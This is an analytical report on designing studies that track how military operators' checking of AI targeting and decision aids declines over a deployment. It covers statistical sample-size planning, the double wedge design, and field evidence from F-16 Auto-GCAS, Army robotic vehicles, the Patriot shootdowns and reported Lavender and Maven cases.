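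Such designs are uncommon. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, only 51 of which dealt with changes in people's behavior during the trial. Some trials switch the algorithm on and off at random from one decision to the next, which is efficient but can give biased results if earlier use affects later decisions. The staggered design avoids this bias but gives less precise estimates because it divides people among many schedules. One of their examples spreads 20 decision-makers over five periods, which would leave far too few in each group to estimate a miss rate. When participants are scarce, they advise considering a simpler comparison of people with and without the algorithm, but that comparison cannot isolate habituation.

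### Pooling units and using earlier evidence

Few programs will have 54 crews to study, so evaluators may combine results from several units or aids. Hooey and colleagues pooled flight studies by adding up the missed events and dividing by the total number of events. If pilots missed one event of five in a small study and 30 of 50 in a large one, the pooled miss rate would be 31 of 55, or 56 percent. This gives large studies more weight, which is sensible if all the studies measure the same thing.

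The result can depend heavily on which studies are pooled. Hooey and colleagues found that pilots missed 29 percent of events outside the window and 39 percent of those inside the cockpit. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, drew on much the same literature but found the opposite pattern, with 55 percent missed outside and 19 percent inside. The second analysis sorted 35 studies by five characteristics, such as where the event occurred and whether it was a complete surprise, which produced 32 combinations, several with no data. Evaluators would face the same difficulty with military records if they tried to separate units by aid, terrain, workload and weeks of experience.

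A *hierarchical model* is a compromise between treating units as identical and treating each one separately. It moves each unit's miss rate toward the overall average, and moves it further when the unit has less data. Suppose the average is 40 percent and the model gives it the weight of ten operators, four of whom missed. A unit with three misses in four first failures then gets an estimate of seven in 14, or 50 percent, instead of 75. A unit with none in four gets 29 percent instead of zero. These estimates are more believable than the raw rates, and a commander who used them would be less likely to punish or praise a unit for four events. But the model has to estimate from the data how much units differ, and with only a few units that estimate will be poor. The model also cannot correct for unnoticed misses, which would lower every unit's figure.

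Evaluators can also begin with evidence from earlier studies, in the form of a *prior*, a statement of how likely each possible miss rate was before the new data arrived. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe a convenient kind of prior that works like a set of imaginary earlier cases. If the prior counts as *a* misses among *a* + *b* operators, and *r* of *n* new operators miss, the updated estimate is

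(a + r) / (a + b + n)

Suppose none of 30 operators misses a first failure. If the evaluator starts with a prior equivalent to two misses among ten operators, roughly the rate in the 88-student experiment, the estimated miss rate is two in 40, or 5 percent. If the evaluator gives the same 20 percent the weight of 100 operators, the estimate is 20 in 130, or 15 percent. The threefold difference comes entirely from the evaluator's confidence in the laboratory result. The share of people accepting a wrong diagnosis in that simulator ranged from 20 to 75 percent across experiments, so a heavy weight on any one experiment would be hard to defend.

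Choosing a supposedly neutral prior does not avoid the problem. In an example by Winkler and colleagues, none of the 167 patients given a new drug has a serious reaction. The upper limit on the risk ranges from almost zero to 1.8 percent, depending on which common neutral prior the analyst chooses. Winkler and colleagues recommend using realistic prior information and reporting the whole range of plausible values.

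They also warn against using a worst-case figure in later calculations, even though it seems cautious. One of them had a newborn daughter who received the first positive result in a screening program after about 13,000 correct negatives. A worst-case false-positive rate implied a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder, but their best estimate gave 5.3 percent, so the seemingly cautious assumption made the disorder look less likely. Evaluators of an aid would make a similar mistake if they set the week-one miss rate at 10 percent, its upper limit when none of 30 operators missed. A true rise from 2 to 10 percent by month three would then look like no change.

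### Near misses and checking as substitutes

Evaluators could instead count near misses, such as wrong cues that an operator accepts but a colleague catches before anyone acts. These are more common than accidents and reveal real errors. However, an operator who learns of her near miss has also learned that the aid can fail, so, as with first failures, each operator provides only one observation unaffected by that knowledge. The count will also fall if the colleagues become less careful, making the unit appear safer.

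Measuring how often operators check cues avoids the once-only problem, because checking can be observed on correct cues as well as wrong ones. Hale's log contains about 1,800 decisions in 90 days. Even a small experiment can benefit. In the 88-student experiment, Reichenbach and colleagues compared the 44 students who worked for two hours. Those who had seen an early failure checked only about five percentage points more of the necessary readings than those who had not, but the difference was statistically significant. Only five of the 44 accepted the final error, too few to compare the groups.

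To estimate the miss rate from how often operators check, evaluators need to know how often checking catches a wrong cue. Suppose operators who open the map catch 80 percent of wrong cues, and those who don't catch none. If the rate of opening the map falls from 90 to 40 percent, the expected miss rate rises from 28 to 68 percent. Evaluators could estimate this rise within weeks, without waiting for a failure.

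The calculation assumes that the 80 percent stays the same, and there is reason to doubt that it would. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues described earlier, some students opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, usually without taking in what they saw. Of the 77 who caught the error, all but four could recall every reading they had checked. If months of correct cues made operators look at the map less attentively, the share of errors caught by those who open it might fall from 80 to 50 percent. The miss rate would then rise from 28 to 55 percent while the source-opening rate stayed at 90. Forty staged errors late in a deployment, each given to a different operator who still opens the map, would measure that share to within about 15 points, which is enough to detect a fall of this size.

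## Sample sizes and study designs for following reliance over weeks

Evaluators can use the interaction log to follow Sergeant Hale's checking throughout a deployment. They have to decide how many operators to follow and for how long, and how to separate the effect of the aid from the effects of other changes in the unit over three months.

### A starting level and a slope for each operator

The usual model gives each operator a straight line. If *y* is her source-opening rate in week *t*, in percentage points, then

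y = a + b · t + e

where *a* is her starting level, *b* is her slope (the change in her rate per week), and *e* is noise, the distance between that week's rate and her line. Hale sees about 140 cues a week. If she opened the map for half of them on average, chance alone would typically move her weekly rate by about 4 points, and a run of night shifts or unusual cues would move it further.

Evaluators mostly want to know the average slope across operators. The variance of their estimate is

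(τ² + σ² / Σ(t − t̄)²) / N

Here *N* is the number of operators, τ is the standard deviation of their slopes (how much their rates of change differ), and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The weeks of measurement are *t*, and t̄ is their average. Σ(t − t̄)² is the sum of their squared distances from that average, so it grows with the number of measurements and especially with the time they span. *Power formulas for mixed effects models with random slope and intercept* (Zhao and Edland, 2021) gives a version for comparing two groups and applies it to Alzheimer's disease trials.

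For an 80 percent chance of detecting an average slope of *d*, a study needs

N = 7.85 · (τ² + σ² / Σ(t − t̄)²) / d²

Suppose that slopes vary by 1 point a week, that the noise is 10 points, and that operators' source-opening rate really falls by half a point a week on average. Nine weekly measurements, from week 0 to week 8, give a Σ(t − t̄)² of 60. Noise then adds 100/60, or 1.67, to the τ² of 1, and the study needs about 84 operators. With thirteen weekly measurements, the sum is 182, noise adds only 0.55, and the study needs 49 operators. More measurements can reduce the noise term almost to zero, but τ² remains, so the study always needs at least about 32 operators.

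This floor exists because operators differ. In the example, checking falls on average, but nearly a third of operators check slightly more each week. Even if a study measured 20 operators perfectly, those 20 might not be typical, and the study would have only a 61 percent chance of detecting the decline.

Steeper declines are much easier to detect. If the average rate fell by one point a week, about 13 operators with 13 weekly measurements each would be enough, or a few more after correcting for small samples. Hale's checking declined far faster than that.

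The required number of operators also depends heavily on τ, which a program will not know before its first study. With thirteen measurements, the study needs 26 operators if τ is 0.5 and 143 if τ is 2. Zhao and Edland recommend repeating the calculation over a range of plausible values, because a small pilot study estimates τ and σ poorly.

Comparing two groups takes more people. To find out whether training slows the decline by half a point a week, evaluators need 98 operators in each group, each measured thirteen times. If training helps some operators much more than others, slopes will vary more in the trained group. Increasing τ from 1 to 1.5 in that group alone raises the number needed to 137 per group. Zhao and Edland warn that planners usually overlook this difference in variation.

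### Adding weeks and adding operators

The table applies the formula to several schedules, assuming that every measurement is equally noisy.

| Schedule | Time covered | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 weekly measurements | 8 weeks | 84 |
| 17 measurements, two a week | 8 weeks | 63 |
| 2 measurements, first and last week | 12 weeks | 75 |
| 13 weekly measurements | 12 weeks | 49 |
| 6 measurements, three at each end | 12 weeks | 46 |
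| 25 weekly measurements | 24 weeks | 34 |

Two measurements twelve weeks apart give a more precise estimate of change than nine spread over eight weeks. Brandmaier, Lindenberger and McCormick (2024), in *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change*, found the same pattern in studies of human development: precision depended mainly on how long a study lasted, and extra measurements within the same period added little. If change follows a straight line, the best schedule puts half the measurements at the start and half at the end.

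In *Bayesian sample size determination for longitudinal intervention studies*, Lösener and Moerbeek (2025) simulated studies of two groups totalling 100 people and counted how often the data gave convincing evidence of a real difference between the groups' rates of change. Nine measurements over four units of time gave such evidence in 35 percent of simulations, and spreading the nine over eight units raised this to 73 percent. In the eight-unit design, measuring six times as often raised the figure only to 84 percent, while doubling the number of people raised it to 97 percent.

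A program with one deployment to study should therefore follow its operators for the whole deployment before measuring them more often. Extending the study from 12 weeks to 24 would reduce the required sample by only 15 operators, and few units keep the same people and software that long. After the first deployment, adding operators is usually a better use of resources.

If evaluators instead want to find individual operators who need help, they need more weekly measurements, because adding operators does not make the individual slopes more reliable. Brandmaier and colleagues measure the share of variation in estimated slopes that reflects real differences between people. In the example, that share is 38 percent after nine weekly measurements and 65 percent after thirteen. Even after thirteen, one operator's slope has a margin of error of about 1.5 points a week, so a commander should not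 discipline an operator for an estimated fall of one point a week.

Measuring only at the start and end is risky because reliance may not change in a straight line. Hale's use of the map collapsed in the first month. Measurements in weeks 0 and 12 could not distinguish that collapse from a steady decline, so they could not show whether refresher training in week 8 would come too late. Lösener and Moerbeek also provide calculations for change that is fast at first and then levels off, which may suit new operators better.

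Comparisons between units that were not assigned at random need particular care. Suppose an intelligence unit opens sources for 90 percent of cues in week 0 and an infantry unit for 70 percent. A common method adjusts each operator's later results for her starting level. *The Design of Observational Longitudinal Studies* (Basagaña and Spiegelman, 2022) shows that this adjustment gives biased estimates of the difference in slopes when the groups start at different levels. Comparing the slopes directly avoids this bias, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the two units would have changed differently anyway.

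### Four effects and the double wedge design

A falling slope shows that operators changed, but something other than the aid may have caused the change. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects to separate the causes. Evaluators could add a fourth group, which has just lost the aid, to the day-80 test with the relief agency's tanker.

| Group | Operators who mistake the tanker for a launcher |
|---|---|
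| Never had the aid | 10% |
| Receives the aid for the first time on day 80 | 30% |
| Has had the aid since day 1 | 50% |
| Had the aid since day 1 and loses it on day 80 | 18% |

The *immediate effect* compares first-time users with people who never had the aid, and in this example it adds 20 percentage points of error. The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users and adds another 20. The *global effect* is always the sum of those two, here 40 points. The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the aid with people who never had it. The 8 extra points of error in this comparison would be a sign of *deskilling*. A unit would want to know about that before an enemy jams the aid's data link.

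The aid is wrong in this scene, so all the effects are harmful. Across all cues, an accurate aid may prevent more errors than it causes, and habituation may help. Evaluators should therefore calculate the effects both for wrong cues and for all cues.

A global effect can be small because two large effects cancel out. If an aid confuses people at first and helps them later, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic practice before real use. If it helps at first and the benefit shrinks, they suggest regular refresher training, or showing the aid's recommendations only for the decisions where they help most. The benefit could shrink because people accept every recommendation or because they have started to ignore the aid, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which.

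Their staggered design, which they call the *double wedge*, estimates all four effects. Some people start or stop using the aid at random dates, some always have it, and some never do. At any date, evaluators can compare new users with long-term users, and people who have just stopped with people who never had the aid. The more familiar *stepped wedge* has only the staggered starts.

The drawback is that each comparison uses few people. Wang and Baiocchi's formula for dividing up participants would split 100 operators over five periods into about 15 who never have the aid, 12 who always have it, 42 who start late and 30 who stop early. The estimate of the habituation effect in the last period would compare about 12 long-term users with 12 new ones. For a single yes-or-no test like the tanker, the margin of error would be about 40 percentage points.

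Switching the aid on and off at random from cue to cue takes fewer resources, but it gives biased results when habits carry over from one cue to the next. Suppose a new user accepts 30 percent of wrong cues and a fully habituated one accepts 50 percent. An operator who sees the aid's output for half of her cues may become only half habituated and accept 40 percent. The study would measure an increase of 10 percentage points instead of 20, and following her for longer would not correct the error.

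Wang and Baiocchi calculate that a long study understates an aid's benefit to overall accuracy by 9 percentage points if the aid is right 95 percent of the time, appears for half of the decisions, and full habituation makes people 20 points more likely to agree with it. A biased design can still be the better choice. In their simulations of people gradually accepting more of the algorithm's output, the double wedge estimated the average global effect more accurately only with more than about 175 decision-makers if habituation was strong, and more than about 3,700 if it was weak. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. However, randomizing each decision cannot isolate the other three effects without further assumptions about how people adapt.

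Existing trials provide little evidence about these effects. Few of the 274 trials in the review tested for changes with repeated use, although every trial gave some people the algorithm repeatedly. Three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases.

### How military units differ from the design's assumptions

The double wedge assumes that one person's use of the aid does not affect another's decisions. In a drone crew, it almost certainly would. An operator without the aid could look at a neighbor's screen. Crews may also compete for strike aircraft. If crews with the aid report more launchers, they may take most of the available aircraft, which changes the work of crews without it. Wang and Baiocchi describe a similar problem in hospitals with a limited number of intensive-care beds.

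Wang and Baiocchi's remedy is to assign whole groups or sites, chosen so that people in different groups are unlikely to influence one another. In the military, these would be crews or bases. With a correlation of 0.1 within crews of five, the first example needs 69 operators instead of 49. Wang and Baiocchi leave a full analysis of the grouped design to future work.

Commanders may also refuse to go without an aid for a whole deployment, or to give one up halfway through. Staggered starts are easier to arrange because a program rarely equips every unit on the same day and can draw lots to set the order. Crews still waiting can run the aid silently, with the software recording what it would have marked but not showing it to them. For staggered stops, evaluators could give operators a simulator session without the aid.

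The design also assumes that the algorithm stays fixed. Suppose a developer updates the aid between weeks 6 and 7, and operators' source-opening rate immediately falls six points and stays there. A straight line fitted to thirteen weekly measurements would show a decline of 0.7 points a week, more than the half-point weekly decline in the example, even though the rate fell all at once. The fall might even be sensible if the new version makes fewer errors.

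The simplest protection is to freeze the software for the length of the study, except for urgent fixes. If the developer cannot wait, the program can release the update to randomly chosen crews first and compare them with the rest. At a minimum, the log should record which software version produced each cue, so that analysts can estimate the jump in reliance at an update separately from the gradual trend. An aid that keeps learning from its users changes continually, and Wang and Baiocchi's framework does not yet cover that case.

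Changes in mission tempo can also look like habituation. If the rate at which operators open the map falls 4 points for every ten extra cues a day, and their load rises from 20 cues a day to 35 over twelve weeks, the rate will fall by half a point a week from workload alone. Analysts can adjust for the number of cues waiting if busy and quiet weeks alternate, but not if every crew gets steadily busier, because workload and experience then rise together. The adjustment can also remove part of the habituation effect, since an operator who stops checking can handle more cues and may receive more.

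Staggered starts help here as they do with fatigue, because new and long-term users face the same tempo at the same time.

### How often to measure and how measuring changes behavior

Logging takes none of the operators' time, so evaluators can summarize the log every week. Daily summaries would contain only 20 cues each and add little information about the slope, though they could help evaluators find when a sudden change happened.

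Trust questionnaires on a fixed schedule capture the level of trust well but cannot identify the event that changed it, according to *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024). If a robot behaves erratically and then completes its task, a rating taken at the end combines both events, whereas a person who can rate at any time may respond to the erratic behavior at once. Hale could have a button for rating trust at any time, alongside a short weekly questionnaire. The questionnaire would still be necessary because an operator who never presses the button may have stable trust or may be busy.

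Simulator probes take the most time and are noisy. With four wrong cues in a session, an operator who would accept half of them in the long run will often accept one or three, which puts the measured rate 25 percentage points off. Detecting a rise of half a percentage point a week in wrong-cue acceptance would take about 245 operators, with probes on days 0, 30, 60 and 90. Probes at the start and end of the deployment provide most of the information about the rate of change. A probe in the middle shows whether the change is steady and provides some follow-up data on operators who leave early.

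Measuring people can also change what they do. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (*Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, 2020) combined 43 randomized comparisons covering about 104,000 participants. Asking people questions shifted their later behavior by 0.06 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.21 for physical activity, but close to zero (−0.02) in the six studies that registered their plans in advance.

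If operators' source-opening rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a shift of 0.06 standard deviations is about one point and a shift of 0.21 is about four. A four-point effect could hide most of a six-point decline. But the studies behind these figures concern health behavior such as exercise and vaccination, and they may not predict how operators respond to questions about an aid.

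Other kinds of measurement may have larger effects. French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, cite good evidence that people walk more when they wear a step counter, particularly one they can read. A screen that showed Hale how often she opens sources would similarly be a form of training. Simulator probes carry a greater risk, because an operator who catches a planted error may check more afterward. Evaluators should not reveal the answers between sessions, but they cannot prevent an operator from noticing a planted error.

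French and colleagues recommend using records that exist for other purposes, measuring every group in the same way, and giving detailed questionnaires only to some participants. The interaction log is one such record if the unit already keeps it. They also note that people assessed by professionals they see regularly may try to appear competent. Operators may do the same if the results reach the officer who writes their performance reports, so evaluators should give commanders results for the crew rather than for individuals.

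The effect of measurement may also wear off. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* warns that people may learn to answer repeated prompts to reflect without thinking about them. If a new questionnaire made operators more careful for only three weeks, the later decline in their checking would look like growing complacency. Evaluators can test for this by asking the weekly questions only in randomly chosen crews and comparing their logs with those of the other crews. For trials at high risk, French and colleagues describe a fuller version, the Solomon four-group design, which randomly assigns both the treatment and the initial measurement.

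### Postings and dropout

Military studies lose many participants, though how many depends on the design. The US Army's Pre/Post Deployment Study surveyed soldiers from three brigades once before they went to Afghanistan in 2012 and three times after they returned. *Social network size and personality traits independently and prospectively predict distress disorders* reports that only 60 percent of eligible soldiers completed all four surveys. *Effects of prior deployments and perceived resilience on anger trajectories* required only the first survey and one of the last two, so it could use about 95 percent.

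Smaller studies have lost a larger share of their participants. In *What pre-deployment and early post-deployment factors predict health function after combat deployment?*, 53 percent of 790 National Guard and Reserve soldiers completed the survey after their return. Only 23 of the others declined to continue, and researchers could not find the remaining 345. Among the Marines in *Predictors of Risk and Resilience for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, dropout was highest just after deployment and six months later, when unit membership was changing most.

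A study of reliance can avoid much of this dropout by taking its last measurement before the unit goes home, though some operators will still leave early because of injury, promotion or a new posting. Researchers have collected data in the field before. *Psychological distress across the deployment cycle* analyzes complete responses from 1,142 soldiers surveyed during a deployment to Afghanistan.

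Evaluators should keep the data from operators who leave. If a third left after week 6 of a twelve-week study, analyzing only those who stayed would raise the number of operators needed from 49 to 73. Including data from the early weeks of those who left would reduce the 73 to about 63.

Departures bias the estimate as well as making it less precise if the people who leave differ from those who stay. *High executive functioning is associated with reduced posttraumatic stress after trauma exposure* lost 38 percent of its 1,373 Marines to follow-up after deployment, and those Marines had reported more stress symptoms beforehand. Fitting a separate line to each operator helps because it compares her with herself. But the model still assumes that the recorded data account for any link between leaving and reliance. If commanders move operators for carelessness that the log does not show, the estimated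 decline will be too small.

Replacements also complicate the average. An operator who arrives in week 8 is a useful comparison because she is a new user among experienced ones, but she wasn't chosen at random and may copy the habits of the crew she joins. Analysts should count her weeks of experience from her own first day with the aid.

### A plan for one deployment

Suppose Hale's program can study 12 crews of five for 13 weeks. Before deployment, all 60 operators review 40 cues in the simulator, four of them wrong. Six crews, chosen at random, use the aid from week 0. The other six run it silently and begin using it in week 6. The developer freezes the software, and the log records its version, each operator's decisions and the number of cues waiting. Half the crews in each group answer three trust questions every week, while the rest answer them only at the start and end of their time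 with the aid. In the last week, everyone still in the unit takes a second simulator test with new cues, followed by a short interview.

The plan takes about four hours of simulator time per operator and uses no false cues in live work. The table shows the smallest changes the plan would have an 80 percent chance of detecting. The calculations assume that ten operators leave and that the correlation within crews is 0.1. All other values come from the earlier examples.

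| Question | Smallest change the plan would probably detect |
|---|---|
| Does checking decline on average? | 0.7 points a week, or 8 points over 12 weeks |
| Do long-term users check less than new users in week 6? | 20 points |
| Do operators accept more wrong cues in the simulator by the end? | 14 points, such as a rise from 13 to 27 percent |

If checking collapsed among half the operators, as it did with Hale, this plan would almost certainly detect it, and the week 6 comparison would show whether new users under the same conditions behaved differently. A slow decline would be harder to explain, because at half a point a week, long-term users would be only three points below new ones by week 6, a gap far too small for this study to detect. Starting all 12 crews in week 0 would lower the smallest detectable decline from 0.7 to about 0.6 points a week, but would leave no way to separate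 the effect of habituation from that of a rise in tempo.

The plan could not measure deskilling, because every crew eventually receives the aid. It also could not show whether operators are more likely to miss the aid's first failure when it comes late in a deployment. Testing that would require many more people or staged errors. The plan could detect a large effect of the weekly questions, but not an effect of only a few points.

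Even if the estimated slope were exactly zero, a true fall of six points over twelve weeks would remain plausible. If opening the map catches 80 percent of wrong cues, as assumed earlier, such a fall would raise the miss rate by about five points, or 24 more missed first failures in a force of 500 operators. Repeating the plan with a second unit of the same size would lower the detectable decline to about half a point a week, and by then the first deployment would have supplied real values of τ and σ.

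## Field studies and incident reports from military units

The closest thing to a long-term military study of reliance followed US Air Force F-16 pilots for about three years after they received a system that can take control of the aircraft. That is much longer than any single deployment, but the researchers mostly used surveys and interviews. Other evidence comes from an Army experiment with armed robotic vehicles and from incidents in which people apparently trusted an automated system that was wrong.

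### F-16 pilots and the collision avoidance system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) protects pilots who are about to fly into the ground, for instance because they have lost consciousness. When it detects an imminent impact, it temporarily takes control and flies the aircraft clear (Lachance, 2015, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*). The Air Force added it to the F-16 fleet in September 2014, and by February 2015 it had been credited with its first save, of an F-16 over Syria.

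Unlike Sergeant Hale's aid, Auto-GCAS is conventional automation that follows fixed rules and gives the pilot no cue to accept or reject. A pilot relies on it by leaving it switched on and possibly by flying closer to the ground than she otherwise would.

From 2015 to 2018, engineering professor Nhut Ho, Air Force psychologist Joseph Lyons and their colleagues studied operational pilots. They visited bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, and sent out an online survey. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarizes the results by year.

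| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust, as Lyons describes it | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors added to their uncertainty. Some units flew with it switched off. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) describes that year's survey in more detail. The survey linked trust to characteristics of the pilots, what they had learned about the system, and the situation. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) concluded from the first-year interviews that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept a healthy skepticism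 about it.

Saves raised pilots' trust considerably. According to Lyons, the tipping point came in the second year, when the system saved a student pilot and video of the event spread among pilots. By the third year the video was "kind of legendary," and saves of a student and an instructor had convinced most pilots to trust the system.

Lyons does not define the activation rate, but it appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an activation. If so, about two-thirds of pilots in the third year had never had the system take over, yet their trust was very high. They must have based that trust largely on training and other people's stories. An evaluator who modeled each operator's trust only from the successes and failures that operator had experienced would miss this influence. Because stories spread, one famous save or failure could also change reliance in many units at once.

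A *nuisance activation* occurs when the system takes control although the pilot is in no danger. The Air Force worried about these before fielding the system, and *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), a study involving test pilots, lists the "nuisance budget" among its subjects. In the second year of the field study, operational pilots grew concerned about a new source of nuisance activations, but trust continued to rise. By the third year, engineers had a fix on the way, and pilots could understand and predict the problem.

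Ho and colleagues had similarly found that, in the first year, activations did not appear to damage the system's reputation and pilots attributed faults to hardware. In the laboratory studies described earlier, however, each wrong answer from an aid lowered trust by several points. The results may differ because pilots forgive errors they can explain.

### What the F-16 study can say about reliance

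Pilots had good reason to trust Auto-GCAS more over time, because it was saving lives, they were learning how it worked, and engineers were using the researchers' findings to improve it. To show that pilots had come to rely on it too much, the researchers would have needed to compare pilots' behavior with the system's actual limits.

Pilots came to use an Auto-GCAS display meant to warn of a last-second rescue as an aid to ordinary flying. As an activation approaches, the system shows the pilot a pair of chevrons that move toward each other. Ho and colleagues warned in the first year that this cue could change how pilots fly. By the third year, according to Lyons, pilots had incorporated the chevrons into training and operations for strafing, in which they dive toward a ground target and fire their guns.

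That could be a sensible use of accurate information. It could also lead pilots to pull out of dives later than they would by their own judgment, leaving less margin if the terrain data are wrong. Flight recorder data could help distinguish these possibilities by showing, month by month, the altitude at which each pilot pulled out and how close the chevrons were. Lyons reports no such measurements.

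Some of the apparent growth in trust may also reflect changes in who answered the survey. Responses fell from 142 to 77, and Lyons does not say whether the same pilots took part each year. Skeptics dropping out is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the interviews show the same increase in trust and include specific reasons for it. But turnover could easily explain some of it, because pilots who arrived in the third year learned about Auto-GCAS as part of their regular training and had not experienced its early errors.

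Evidence about rare events such as activations also builds up slowly. Between the first and third years, the share of pilots without an activation fell from about 90 to 66 percent. If the same pilots flew throughout and two years passed, each pilot had an activation about once every six and a half years on average. Following 60 pilots for a year would yield only about nine first activations, and many of those would be correct. Researchers can collect 60 questionnaire answers in a week, which helps explain why they use questionnaires in the field.

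### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson

In 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, were reluctant to use automation at all. The Army gave a platoon prototype armed robotic vehicles, which soldiers controlled from inside modified armored vehicles. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, studied twelve soldiers. Eight worked in four crews, driving the robotic vehicles or firing their weapons, and the other four operated the vehicles that carried the crews.

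Each robotic vehicle crew completed seven live-fire engagements. Evaluators awarded up to 100 points for each, and 70 was a qualifying score.

| Crew | Qualifying scores, of 7 | Total points, of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew 3 | 7 | 689 |
| Crew 6 | 7 | 685 |
| Crew 4 | 6 | 600 |
| Crew 7 | 3 | 299 |

Crew 7 was the least experienced and took too long to find and destroy its targets. The other crews did well, but their scores did not mean they trusted the robots. On a scale from 1 to 7, the soldiers who drove the robotic vehicles rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.6 on average, and the gunners rated it at 3.5. The drivers rated the vehicles' autonomous capability at 1.4 on average, and the gunners rated it at 2.0.

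Brewer and colleagues report that soldiers chose to do many tasks manually and were slow to adopt the new technology despite substantial training. The soldiers may have had good reason, because the vehicles were early prototypes with technical faults and the Army limited their speed in autonomous mode for safety. A soldier who needed to move quickly would take the controls even if she trusted the software completely.

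Good gunnery scores could thus reflect the soldiers' manual skills more than the performance of the automation. Brewer and colleagues do not report how often soldiers took manual control or what the automation was doing when they did, so readers cannot tell whether soldiers intervened sensibly or rejected automation that was working. They also report only one average rating for each role, which cannot show whether soldiers became more willing to use the vehicles as they gained experience.

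The gunners gave low ratings to the vehicles' ability to drive themselves, although they did not use that function. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners adopted the drivers' opinion. If so, the eight soldiers' ratings were not independent.

Brewer and colleagues also analyzed what crews said to each other in four of the gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard," made up 6 to 8 percent of the language in most runs but only about 4 percent in the run with the lowest score. Four runs are far too few to establish a pattern. But crews already talk over recorded channels, so the method could supplement an interaction log with little extra work for operators. If a crew that once discussed what it saw on the map began only to read out the aid's answer, researchers could detect the change in the recordings.

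### Newer studies

More recent work has begun to examine changes over time. Wang and six coauthors (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of flight tests, conducted from 2021 to 2023, of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot on board. They used three existing models of trust to interpret how people's trust and behavior varied during normal autonomous flight. However, a test campaign involves a system still in development and people whose job is to look for its faults, so they have more reason to stay alert than an operator who has many cues to get through.

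None of these studies logged operators' reliance on a fielded military AI system over months. The F-16 researchers followed a fielded system for long enough but mostly measured attitudes, and the Army's simulator study of 17 aviators recorded behavior for only a few minutes at a time. A military service may have suitable unpublished logs, particularly for targeting aids. Without them, outsiders have to learn about months of use largely from reports of serious incidents.

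### The Patriot shootdowns

Official investigations provide a fairly full account of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. On March 23, a US Patriot battery near the Kuwait-Iraq border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence published a board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, using criteria that were too broad for the conditions in Iraq. The Tornado's electronic identification system had probably failed, and the battery was still waiting for its own communications equipment, which made it harder to consult other units. The board also found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system, and that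 this training had not focused on false alarms.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had waited, according to the board. Razin and Alexander's judgment that the operators had time to recognize the error is therefore defensible, but the crew had to use that minute while under apparent attack, whereas Hale could spend three minutes on each cue in her first week.

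The US Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and released a summary in 2005. The panel described the system's operation as largely automatic and, like the British board, found that crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training.

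These findings are good evidence that uncritical trust contributed to the deaths, but weak evidence that trust grew with operational use, because the war was only a few days old when the Tornado crew died. Crews formed the habit of accepting Patriot's classifications mainly in training, so a study that began on their first day in Iraq would have started too late to observe this.

### Lavender and Maven

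The evidence on Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, is much more contested. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* published an investigation based on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. According to the summary of the report in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), officers often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system's choices early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Some officers told the magazine they spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

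The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts, a tool of that name existed and analysts used it. The claims about the error rate and the 20-second checks come from the anonymous officers, and outsiders have no public log to check either version against.

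Under the assumptions used earlier for Hale's aid, an aid that is wrong one time in ten warrants about nine minutes of checking per cue. If the officers' account is accurate, the reviewers spent about 4 percent of that time, which is far too little.

But brief checks would not necessarily show complacency. According to the magazine, about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists and did not require officers to examine the underlying intelligence. In that case the decline in checking came from an order. An interaction log would record 20 seconds whether an officer had grown careless or was following instructions, so evaluators also need a record of the instructions.

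On the first day of the US war with Iran in 2026, the bombing of an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating attributes the bombing to outdated data that had probably entered the targeting process, and notes that the role of Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI command-and-control software, remains unclear. Maven made it possible for US forces to strike 1,000 targets that day. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded with upgrades intended to make the system recheck the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target.

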